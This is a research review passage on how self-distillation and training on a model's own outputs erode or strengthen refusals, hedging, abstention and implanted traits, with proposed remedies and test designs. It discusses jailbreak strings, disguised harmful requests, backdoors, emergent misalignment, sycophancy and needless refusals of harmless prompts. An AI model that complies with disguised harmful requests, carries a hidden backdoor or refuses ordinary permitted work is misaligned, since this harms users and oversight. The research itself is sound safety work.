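Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar effect in seven models whose memories came only from harmless tasks. In one test with harmful web-browsing tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 51% when it could use its memory. Replacing the memory with neutral instructions of the same length gave a rate of 38%, so the longer prompt did not cause the increase. The researchers attribute it to the content of the memories, which mostly recorded how to carry out tasks and not when to decline them.

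Context-conditioned self-distillation could make this temporary effect last. If the teacher had such memories in its prompt and some training requests were harmful, the student would learn to refuse less often even without the memories. Neither study tested this, but it could happen even with a fixed teacher, because the memories already reduce refusals before any training.

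## When behaviours persist or self-distillation protects them

Training a model on its own outputs often leaves its behaviour much as it was, and can make refusals more common. In May 2026, Roe and colleagues reported on more than a thousand models trained in repeated rounds of this kind. They gave each starting model a conspicuous trait and tracked it from round to round. The trait usually held steady or faded. It grew reliably only under preference training in which each round continued from the previous round's weights.

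### Implanted traits over many rounds

The seven traits were a mystical, effusive tone (which the researchers call "bliss"), superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about NVIDIA shares, and a misaligned habit of giving risky financial advice. The researchers implanted each trait by fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples written by another language model. In the basic loop, this seed model answered everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. That copy then wrote the training data for the next fresh copy.

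A judge model scored the trait from 1 to 100 on 12 test questions. The researchers counted a run as amplifying the trait if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

The outcome depended heavily on the amount of data. With 250 or 1,000 sampled answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly level, and with enough seed examples it lasted for at least 20 rounds. With a few dozen answers, results were erratic. In one setting, 24 seed examples of superstitious optimism led to a steep rise, while 26 led to a fall almost to zero by the sixth round. Fading would be expected if each new copy learns only part of the trait from a small batch, and the next copy learns only part of that.

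In a second version, models continued short opening phrases into free-form documents, which resembles training on web text. Only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment. The NVIDIA trait is somewhat relevant to hedging, because the judge also scored general caution on questions such as whether to buy a house or eat a lunch left in a hot car.

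Amplification was hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues repeated amplified runs of the chat version with new random seeds, and 43 of 170 repeats amplified again. Only one of 170 did when they also retrained the seed model. When a trait grew, the text usually deteriorated as well; for example, the most optimistic model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

These experiments do not directly test minority behaviours. Every seed example displays the trait, so the model learns it as a general way of answering, and the questions in the loop constantly give the trait a chance to appear. The researchers made the trait weaker in some seed models, but the score averages intensity across answers. A score of 20 could mean that a fifth of the answers are thoroughly superstitious or that all of them are slightly so.

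An implanted trait is also easier to lose than a refusal would be, because each fresh copy starts with the original model's refusals but without the trait. As the trait fades, the model returns to its original behaviour.

### Why the starting weights mattered in preference training

For preference training, Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO). In each pair of responses, the preferred one came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, as if users always liked the newest version better. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

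$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of the round, $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss discourages moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls only if the model comes to favour the preferred response more than it did at the start of the round, even if it already favoured that response then.

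A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let $d_t$ be the amount by which the log-odds of showing the trait exceed the original model's after round $t$, and suppose each round shifts the log-odds by $k$ times the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. That gap is $d_t$, so

$$d_{t+1}=(1+k)\,d_t \quad \text{(continuing)}, \qquad d_{t+1}=k\,d_t \quad \text{(restarting)}$$

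With $k=0.5$, four rounds multiply the original shift by about 5 if the weights carry over between rounds, and by about 0.06 if each round restarts. Carrying the weights over amplifies the trait for any positive $k$, but restarting amplifies it only if $k$ is above one, which requires heavy training.

The experiments broadly agree with the calculation. When weights carried over between rounds, bliss grew strongly, contempt for humanity moderately and misalignment very little. When each round restarted from the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded. The one exception used a learning rate that did not decay and a large dataset in each round. Its score stopped rising after the second round, which the calculation does not predict.

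In the bliss and optimism runs, the seed model scored about the same as the original, so the loop magnified a difference too small for the judge to detect. A nearly absent trait became dominant, which is the opposite of what the rarity argument predicts. The models stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

Roe and colleagues also trained one model continually on its own documents, without preference pairs, and found no amplification, so carrying the weights over was not enough by itself. Preference pairs push the model in a consistent direction, which ordinary training on its own samples does not do on average. The researchers warn that ratings from real users could similarly amplify sycophancy or excessive hedging.

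### Rewriting training data in the model's own words

Self-generated text can also limit the damage that other training does to refusals. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this early on with Llama-2-7b-chat in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Before fine-tuning on a dataset, they gave the model each question with its reference answer and asked it to write its own response, using the reference as a guide. They then trained the model on these responses. For mathematics problems, they kept the original answer whenever the model's response reached a different result.

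They tested safety with harmful requests followed by a fixed string designed to defeat refusals. The original model responded safely to 88.85% of these. The table shows the safe response rate after fine-tuning on each dataset.

| Training data | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes (mixed tasks) | 61.54% | 87.50% |
| Alpaca (mixed tasks) | 52.69% | 86.15% |
| Dolly (mixed tasks) | 26.54% | 72.69% |
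| LIMA (mixed tasks) | 58.08% | 78.08% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 54.81% | 65.58% |
| OpenFunctions (tool use) | 87.31% | 94.42% |
| MagiCoder (programming) | 83.65% | 88.65% |

OpenHermes is the most informative case because its creators had filtered out refusals. Training on the original answers removed almost a third of the model's safe responses, but training on the rewritten ones lowered the rate of safe responses by little more than a percentage point. A behaviour can therefore survive a round of training even if the dataset was built to exclude it.

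Yang and colleagues attribute the protection to familiar wording, which changes the model less during training. When they replaced a growing share of the original answers with rewritten ones, the weights moved less and the model kept more of its safety and other abilities. The protection was incomplete, and after training on rewritten mathematics answers, the safe rate was still 23 points below the original model's. The researchers also detected refusals by keywords and used only one kind of attack.

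The rewriting model has the reference answer in its prompt, much like the teachers that Kim and colleagues found to suppress expressed doubt. The same procedure might therefore preserve refusals while reducing hedging. Yang and colleagues measured safety, helpfulness and knowledge, but not hedging.

### A teacher told to refuse

Newer methods use self-distillation to strengthen refusals directly. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did this for reasoning models, which can become less safe as developers train them to solve harder problems. They had a frozen copy of the model respond to harmful and harmless prompts, adding an instruction to refuse only to the harmful ones. They then discarded the responses that a separate safety classifier flagged as unsafe and trained the model on the rest, without the added instruction.

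The theoretical case for using the model's own responses rests on an identity. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution over responses to a prompt, $\alpha$ the probability that one of them passes the classifier, and $p^+$ the same distribution restricted to responses that pass. For any distribution $r$ over passing responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The first term is the same whoever writes the training text. If half of the model's responses pass, it is 0.69 nats. The second term is zero only when the text follows the model's own distribution of passing responses, so training on that distribution is the smallest change that satisfies the classifier. Adding an instruction to refuse produces more passing responses but moves the text somewhat further from the model. The identity measures how far the training targets are from the model, and does not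 guarantee that the model's other abilities survive.

Training Qwen3-8B on safety data it had generated itself cut harmful responses on HarmBench from 35.1% to 9.1%, while average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. Harmful responses fell in all seven models, with the smallest drop from 67.3% to 53.0%. Training on another model's text was riskier. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from the safety data of a DeepSeek model of similar size, its reasoning score dropped by 22.6 points.

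The instruction to refuse was essential. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling five responses per prompt without it and keeping a prompt only if all five were safe. Qwen3-8B's score on a combined measure of harmful responses and needless refusals then worsened from 19.6% to 21.3%, compared with 4.5% when the teacher had the instruction.

Here the behaviour's rarity on a given prompt does matter. If a model responds safely with probability $\alpha$, the prompt passes this filter with probability $\alpha^5$, which is 77% for a prompt the model handles safely 95% of the time but only 3% for one it handles safely half the time. The filter therefore discards most of the prompts on which the model needs training. An instruction in the teacher's prompt avoids the problem by making refusal common before sampling begins.

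*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* describes an on-policy version in which a frozen teacher receives extra text that encourages it to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The researchers chose the text by its flip rate, the share of harmful prompts on which it changes the teacher's response from unsafe to safe. A higher flip rate led to a safer student in each of three models, across three texts with rates between 9% and 78%.

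They compared this on-policy method with their own reproduction of Lee and colleagues' off-policy one, drawing prompts for both from the same source. The table gives the average rate of harmful responses across three tests and the refusal rate on WildBenign, a set of harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmful: before | Off-policy | On-policy | Harmless refused: before | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
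| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 19.0% | 15.4% | 0.2% | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 14.9% | 11.3% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 0.5% | 27.0% | 8.7% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 14.6% | 8.1% |

Averaged over the five models, the on-policy method scored 4.00 points higher on a combined safety measure and 3.04 points higher on reasoning. But both methods made the models refuse far more harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues had seen almost no increase in most of their models, probably in part because XSTest was their only test of harmless prompts. In the newer comparison, needless refusals on XSTest also stayed at or below about 5%.

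The on-policy method also made models better at refusing harmful requests when the researchers forced their replies to open with compliant words. Under this attack, harmful answers from Qwen3-8B fell from 13% of attempts to none after training. Against attackers who kept revising their requests, the on-policy method did better than the off-policy method in only two of five models.

### Refusing disguised requests

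A model may refuse a plain harmful request but comply when someone disguises it. *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, by Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), uses this difference to defend the model. The student responds to the disguised request, while the teacher, a copy of the same model, is given the plain one and scores the student's response token by token. Training uses only the responses that a judge classifies as harmful, so the student learns to recover from its own mistakes. On ordinary prompts, teacher and student receive the same text, which keeps the student's behaviour close to what it was before.

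The teacher stays fixed within a round, and the trained student replaces it for the next. In tests on 100 harmful requests, every request got past the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in at least one disguise. After five rounds, this was true of 14 requests, compared with 44 for an earlier defence that trains the model to give a fixed refusal. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the number fell from 100 to 8 in seven rounds. Accuracy on general knowledge barely changed.

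The refusals also remained varied. Under the earlier defence, a single sentence made up 99.7% of Qwen's replies to plain harmful requests, whereas after self-distillation the most common reply made up 0.01%. Repeated rounds therefore do not necessarily reduce a behaviour to one stock form.

The method also sharply increased needless refusals. On harmless XSTest prompts, Qwen's compliance fell from 84.0% to 31.2%, and Llama's from 80.0% to 44.0%. Qwen often reacted to words such as "kill" in innocent contexts. For example, it called ending a Python process inappropriate, then explained how to do it. Refusals were even more frequent without the training on ordinary prompts. In a one-round test, Llama's compliance was 75.6% with those prompts and zero without them.

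### Removing unwanted minority behaviours

If repeated self-distillation removed whatever is rare or weak, it should remove rare bad behaviours as well as good ones. research_prime_space (2023) proposed this in a forum post, *Penalize Model Complexity Via Self-Distillation*, which cites the refitting theorem and suggests that complex, power-seeking behaviour would probably disappear after several rounds if it did not help the model on its training data.

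The theorem supports a somewhat weaker claim, because it ranks components by strength rather than usefulness and applies only to students trained from scratch. It doesn't cover language models that start from their teacher's weights.

Further objections came up in the discussion under the post. One was that a simpler model could be just as easy to manipulate with prompts that persuade a chatbot to play a character without restrictions, because doing what the prompt asks may be the simplest rule available. Another concerned backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a secret trigger. If nobody can find an input on which the backdoored model behaves differently from a clean one, self-distillation has nothing to correct. A student trained from scratch would have no examples from which to learn the backdoor, but one that inherited its teacher's weights would probably keep it.

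The discussion ended with a narrower proposal, that self-distillation on a model's original training data might undo deception introduced by later fine-tuning. A 2026 student project tested a related idea on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The students trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, then fine-tuned it for ten rounds on its own unfiltered answers. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 17.5% to 13.5%, a difference of 16 answers out of 400 in a single run, which could be chance.

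A second experiment, with a mild and a severe version of the same misalignment, showed a clearer contrast. Ten rounds reduced misaligned answers from 10.2% to 5.8% in the mild case but raised them from 15.2% to 19.0% in the severe one. The students attribute this to truncated sampling, which discards harmful continuations in the mild case because they are improbable enough, but keeps them in the severe case, so training reinforces them.

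Truncation can also remove rare refusals, so a developer who relies on it to remove harmful responses from a model risks losing protective ones too.

### What separates protection from loss

The table compares these loops with two that caused losses.

| Loop | What pushes the behaviour | Training prompts | Where each update or round starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Praise in the teacher's prompt | Harmful | Latest student, also the new teacher | Most refusals disappear |
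| Kim and colleagues, on-policy | Worked solution in the teacher's prompt | Mathematics | Latest student, with a fixed teacher | Expressed doubt falls |
| Roe and colleagues, chat | Nothing consistent | Everyday advice | Original model | Trait usually holds or fades |
| Roe and colleagues, preference | Preference for the latest model's responses | Everyday advice | Previous round's model | Trait grows |
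| Lee and colleagues | Instruction to refuse | Harmful and harmless | Original model, one round | Refusals increase |
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues | Plain version of a disguised request | Disguised harmful, and harmless | Latest student, also the next teacher | Refusals increase, including needless ones |

The teacher's input best explains whether refusals disappear or spread. The studies by Abdel Sadek and colleagues and by Akhondzadeh and colleagues both used harmful requests and let the student become the next teacher, yet refusals nearly vanished in one and spread too far in the other. The studies differ in other ways, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues' own control, in which an instruction not to help preserved refusals, also supports this explanation. The experiments that protected a behaviour all concern refusals, so whether a suitable teacher could preserve hedging over many rounds remains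 untested.

The choice of prompts determines which behaviours that push affects. Harmful prompts make refusals vulnerable to praise, but they also allow an instruction to refuse to strengthen them. Leaving out harmful prompts does not guarantee safety, since Yang and colleagues' mathematics data weakened refusals despite containing no harmful requests. Harmless prompts are also needed, because a push towards refusal can otherwise spread to everything the model does.

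The starting point affects how far the change can go. Suppose the extra text shifts the teacher's log-odds of a behaviour by $g$ relative to the latest model, and the student closes a fraction $a$ of the gap between its starting point and the teacher. If $d_t$ is the total shift after round $t$, then

$$d_{t+1}=d_t+a\,g \quad \text{(continuing)}, \qquad d_{t+1}=a\,(d_t+g) \quad \text{(restarting)}$$

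The shift grows without limit if the student continues from its latest weights. If it restarts from the original model each round, the shift levels off at $ag/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the fraction of the gap to its teacher that the student closes. This limit is $g$ when the student closes half the gap and $9g$ when it closes 90%. Restarting therefore protects a behaviour mainly when the student copies its teacher imperfectly, in which case it also misses some of the skill the training was meant to teach. With a teacher frozen at the original model, the shift never exceeds $g$, but a worked solution can make $g$ large enough to do harm.

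## Ways to keep rare behaviours and to notice their loss

Sampling more answers in each round makes it less likely that a rare refusal will disappear by chance, but it does not help if the teacher's prompt discourages refusing. A remedy has to address the cause of the loss. Developers often won't know the cause in advance, so they also need tests that detect a loss early and help to explain it.

### Mixing true labels into the targets

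Pure refitting loses weak components because the true labels drop out after the first fit. Borup and Andersen keep them in. Each student trains on a mixture, with weight $\alpha$ on the original labels and $1-\alpha$ on the previous fit's values. If $b_t$ is the fraction of a component left after fit $t$, $d$ is its eigenvalue and $c$ is a fixed penalty, then

$$b_{t+1}=\frac{d}{c+d}\,\big[\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,b_t\big]$$

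With $\alpha=0$, this is pure refitting, and the fraction shrinks towards zero. With a positive $\alpha$, the labels put back a fixed amount each time, and the fraction settles where the gain balances the loss. Setting $b_{t+1}=b_t=b$ gives $b\,(c+\alpha d)=\alpha d$, or

$$b=\frac{d}{d+c/\alpha}$$

A single ordinary fit with the heavier penalty $c/\alpha$ would leave the same amount. The table applies this to the earlier three-component example, with $c=0.1$ and a quarter of the weight on the true labels.

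| | Left of $d=1$ | Left of $d=0.1$ | Left of $d=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.091 |
| Fifth fit, no true labels | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.000006 |
| Limit with 25% true labels | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.024 |

The weakest component no longer vanishes, but it still loses about 73% of what the first fit kept, compared with 21% for the strongest. Borup and Andersen's curve-fitting example usually came close to the limit in fewer than ten rounds.

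A component can survive while the behaviour that depends on it disappears. In the earlier example with two groups of prompts, 5% of prompts were harmful and their similarity to ordinary prompts was 0.5. The model refused when its refusal score was negative. With 25% true labels, that score settles at +0.18, so the model answers every harmful prompt. The true labels need about 60% of the weight to keep the score below zero.

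For a language model, the equivalent of a true label is a response that someone has approved for a given prompt. Approved solutions to programming problems would do little to preserve refusals, so the mixture has to include prompts that the model should refuse.

### Keeping earlier data

Sampling drift builds up when each new batch of outputs replaces the previous one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse did not occur when generated data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it.

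Suppose a pool starts with 100 real answers, two of which are "I don't know", and each round adds 100 answers from a model that matches the pool exactly. The new batch makes up half of the pool in the first round, a third in the second and a quarter in the third, so it moves the overall share less each time. For a starting share $p$ and $M$ samples per round, the variance of that share never exceeds

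$$\frac{p(1-p)}{M}\left(\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\dots\right)\approx 0.645\,\frac{p(1-p)}{M}$$

This is less than the variance from a single round of replacement. In the example, the standard deviation stays below 1.2 percentage points after any number of rounds, compared with 1.4 after one round of replacement. The two original answers also always remain in the pool.

As the pool grows, each round of training takes more compute, unless it uses a random subset of fixed size. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which the error levelled off with such subsets. It also cites work in which collapse persisted despite mixing real and synthetic data, and suggests that long-term stability may require fresh real data in every round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise describes regularly adding real data as an effective way to prevent collapse. Some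 of the disagreement may come from the competing definitions of collapse that Schaeffer and colleagues catalogued.

In self-distillation, answers saved from the starting model can take the place of real data. They preserve that model's refusals and admissions of ignorance, along with its mistakes. Keeping earlier data as new batches are added dilutes a consistent bias but doesn't remove it, because every new batch still carries the bias. Exact sampling and a single training pass are still needed to prevent systematic sharpening, as is recalibration to correct confidence afterwards.

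### Skipping confident tokens

Some remedies change the loss function instead of the data. In *FORTIFAI*, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) proposed truncated cross-entropy, the token-skipping loss that Sumit and colleagues later included in their comparison. The reasoning is that a model assigns unusually high probability to text it generated, so training on that text mostly reinforces outputs that were already likely.

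The researchers tested the method on two small language models over six stages. At each stage, the newest model rewrote all the earlier data and the researchers added a new portion of human-written text, so the share of real data fell from 100% to about a sixth. They then tested whether the model still preferred true statements from the oldest portion to false ones. A Llama model trained with the standard loss fell below 75% accuracy (halfway between guessing and a perfect score) between the first and second generations, while with the truncated loss this took about three generations. The paper's abstract describes this as 2.3 times more resistance to synthetic data, but its conclusion gives a figure of 1.7.

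The truncated loss gave less protection on the broader tests. When the Llama model trained on Wikipedia text, its average score for grammar, common sense and factual recall fell from 65.9% to 59.4% with the standard loss and from 67.8% to 61.1% with the truncated one. Scores were higher throughout with the truncated loss, but they fell by about the same amount.

Shabgahi and colleagues did not measure refusals, but a simple calculation suggests that skipping high-probability tokens could make them more or less common. Suppose a model answers a prompt 96% of the time and refuses 4% of the time, and the choice depends on the first token. Under exact sampling, the upward and downward updates normally cancel out. If the loss skips tokens with a probability above 0.9, the model trains only on the refusals, which would become more common until they reached about 10%. On a prompt that the model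 refuses 96% of the time, the same loss would raise the rate of harmful answers towards 10%.

### How filtering can speed up the loss

Developers often filter generated data to remove bad examples. A filter that compares outputs with a narrow set of good examples can also discard valid but unusual ones. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved that repeatedly keeping the samples closest to a fixed target eventually removes all variety from data that follow a bell curve. This happens even if earlier data accumulate, though more slowly.

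They also simulated data made up of groups of unequal size. The table shows the smallest group's share after 200 rounds.

| Samples per round | Earlier data kept | Earlier data kept, with filter | Data replaced | Data replaced, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 21% | 17% | 11% | 0% |
| 500 | 24% | 16% | 21% | 1% |

When new data replaced old data without a filter, larger samples protected the smallest group, as the theory of drift predicts. With a filter, larger samples made almost no difference, because the filter shifted the data in the same direction every time.

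The same reasoning applies to abstention. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are "I don't know", and a filter keeps a quarter of those and half of all other answers. If each filtered batch replaces the last, the odds of abstaining halve every round, and the rate falls to 0.16% after five rounds, however many answers the model writes. If the filtered batches instead accumulate in a pool with the original data, and each batch is as large as the original set, the rate in the pool is 2.3% after five rounds and keeps falling.

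Qiao and colleagues ran an experiment with image generators in which they gave ten parties reference pictures that overrepresented some classes. After ten rounds, two of three standard filters led to worse pictures than random selection, scoring 115 and 116 against 106 on a measure where lower is better. The third scored 102. Filters that combined information from all ten parties scored 71 and 85. When every party had a representative set, the standard filters reduced the damage.

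The researchers found a similar problem when they repeatedly trained Llama-2-7B on news data, using a filter that favoured text resembling technology articles. The model generalised less well to other topics than with random selection. A filter for self-generated answers therefore needs good examples of refusing, hedging and abstaining among its references, or it will treat these responses as failed attempts to answer.

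### Reserving safety examples

Larger samples and older data do not remove directional pressure, but training can include examples that push against it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) added safety examples to 1,000 science and mathematics examples used to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason at length. Each safety example contained reasoning about a usage policy, followed by a response. After training with only 50 of them, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. However, in about 37% of its safe responses, the reasoning still included arguments for complying, such as an assumption that the user had a harmless purpose. This was a single training run, so it does not show whether 50 examples would be enough over many rounds.

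In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German news summaries and science questions, one after another. At each stage they mixed 500 reserved examples with 5,000 task examples. Of the reserved examples, 350 paired harmful requests with refusals, and 150 paired harmless requests that looked suspicious with helpful answers.

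Training Mistral to imitate the responses supplied in the reserved examples reduced its compliance with harmful requests to 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, but raised its refusals of harmless, suspicious-looking requests by 53.4 points. Training it instead to match the original model's predictions on the same examples reduced harmful compliance by 5.4 points and raised needless refusals by 5.1. Llama showed the same contrast. Without reserved examples, both models complied with more harmful requests than the original models did.

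In both cases, Mistral's refusals rose by about as much on harmless requests as on harmful ones, so neither method made it much better at telling them apart. Matching the original model also preserves its faults. Mistral must have complied with more than half of the harmful requests at the start, because its compliance rate fell by 51 points. This method suits a developer who is satisfied with the starting model, while supplied refusals can correct a model that started out unsafe. Combining the two methods reduced needless refusals but, in Mistral, lost some of the safety gain.

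Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off in agents that learn from stored memories rather than weight updates. They gave the agents 50 harmful tasks alongside harmless ones and controlled what the agents remembered. GPT-4o's unsafe behaviour increased steadily when it had memories of carrying out harmful tasks. Memories of refusing such tasks largely prevented the increase, even when both kinds were mixed, but the agent then completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks.

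*STAR-S* (2026) includes safety examples in self-training. In each of three rounds, the model responds to 5,000 new safety prompts and 1,000 general ones, and a safety classifier filters the responses. The third round also reuses the 1,000 general examples from the first.

Developers can also screen harmless prompts before training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues score each prompt by using gradients to estimate whether an update on it would make unsafe answers to a separate set of harmful requests more likely. They acknowledge that dropping the highest-scoring prompts is only a loose safeguard, since even the prompts they expected to do the least damage weakened Phi-4's refusals. The method also requires an already misaligned copy of the model to supply the unsafe answers.

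### Which remedies have multi-round tests

The table lists the main remedies, including several from earlier sections, with the longest relevant test of each.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Longest test | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels in the targets | Shrinkage | Five successive fits of an image classifier | Accuracy |
| Accumulating data | Sampling drift | Repeated rounds with generative models | Prediction error |
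| Skipping confident tokens | Sharpening | Six stages with small language models | Knowledge, grammar and reasoning |
| Reserved safety examples | Directional pressure | Three stages of fine-tuning on outside data | Refusals |
| Teacher that favours refusing | Directional pressure | Seven rounds | Refusals |
| Frozen teacher | Compounding of small shifts | Many updates in one run | Refusals and expressed doubt |
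| Replaced confidence targets | Directional pressure | Two tasks in succession | Stated confidence |

A remedy has worked over several rounds for only one of the three safety behaviours, refusals. Freezing the teacher preserved refusals in the tests with praise but did not prevent the loss of expressed doubt in mathematics. For abstention, the closest evidence is Li and Gu's ten-step run, which started from a model that had not yet lost anything.

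### Checking each behaviour after every round

Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal the loss of a rare behaviour. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, adding the reserved examples changed refusals greatly but left scores on the three tasks much the same. Testing on random prompts is not much better. If 3% of them call for a refusal, a test of 1,000 includes about 30, and a model that has lost half of its refusals will answer about 15 that it should have refused. Given 1,000 harmful requests, the same model would answer hundreds.

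Each test also needs a counterpart in which the behaviour would be wrong. Harmful requests need to be paired with similar harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything will get a perfect score on the harmful set. Unanswerable questions need answerable versions, such as the same dosage question with the dog's weight included. Tests of hedging need to compare how often the model hedges when it is wrong and when it is right, since doubt is useful mainly where the model is likely to be mistaken.

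To find out whether rarity caused a loss, researchers could track a harmless habit that is as rare as the lost behaviour. For instance, they could teach a model to give oven temperatures in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, using as many examples as they used to teach it to refuse harmful requests. They would then check that recipes are as rare among the prompts as harmful requests, and that the model follows the habit as reliably as it refuses. If refusals later fall from 95% to 60% and the habit falls from 95% to 90%, rarity alone is unlikely to explain most of the lost refusals. The comparison is fair only if recipes resemble ordinary prompts about as closely as harmful requests do, because this resemblance also affects how quickly a behaviour fades.

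Researchers should check for degeneration before interpreting these results. A judge may count unreadable text as a refusal because it does not answer the request, or as compliance because it does not decline. Reading some of the responses also helps, since firm refusals can become vague while the number of refusals stays the same.

To detect lost behaviours, it is better to compare each new model with the starting model than with the previous round's. If a behaviour loses 5% of its remaining rate each round, the drop in any single round looks small, but about 40% of the original rate is gone after ten rounds. Researchers should keep a copy of the starting model and test it with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge as the later models.

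Internal measurements cannot yet replace these tests. Earlier research found that refusal often depends on a single direction in a model's activations, which suggests tracking that direction during training. But when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral on supplied refusals, the direction moved further from its original position than under the other method, yet the model complied with fewer harmful requests. When they removed the direction from Llama altogether, most refusals remained.

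### How many prompts a test needs

If a model abstains at a true rate $p$, the chance of seeing no abstentions in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so zero abstentions in 300 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. With zero in 20 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 14% (the approximation gives 15%). The same rule applies to harmful answers, so showing that their rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without one.

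Detecting a decline takes more. To notice a fall from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$ with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, each of the two models needs about

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. For a fall from 2% to 1%, this comes to roughly 2,300 per round. A fall from 50% to 25% is also a loss of half, but detecting it takes only about 55, so it pays to choose prompts on which the starting model shows the behaviour often. Detecting a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% takes about 430 prompts, close to the 440 in SORRY-Bench.

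Measuring the starting model very precisely reduces the number of trials needed in later rounds. If a behaviour's starting rate is known to be almost exactly 2%, a developer needs about 1,300 trials of each later model to detect a fall to 1%. Frequent testing raises the risk of false alarms, since ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. A developer who tests many behaviours after every round therefore needs a stricter threshold or a second test to confirm any apparent loss.

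These figures assume that every trial is independent. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so a hundred answers to each of 23 prompts provide less information than one answer to each of 2,300 prompts. Using more prompts cannot show whether a loss would recur if the training were repeated. Most of the amplified traits that Roe and colleagues found did not grow again in repeat runs, so testing a remedy also requires several training runs with different random seeds.
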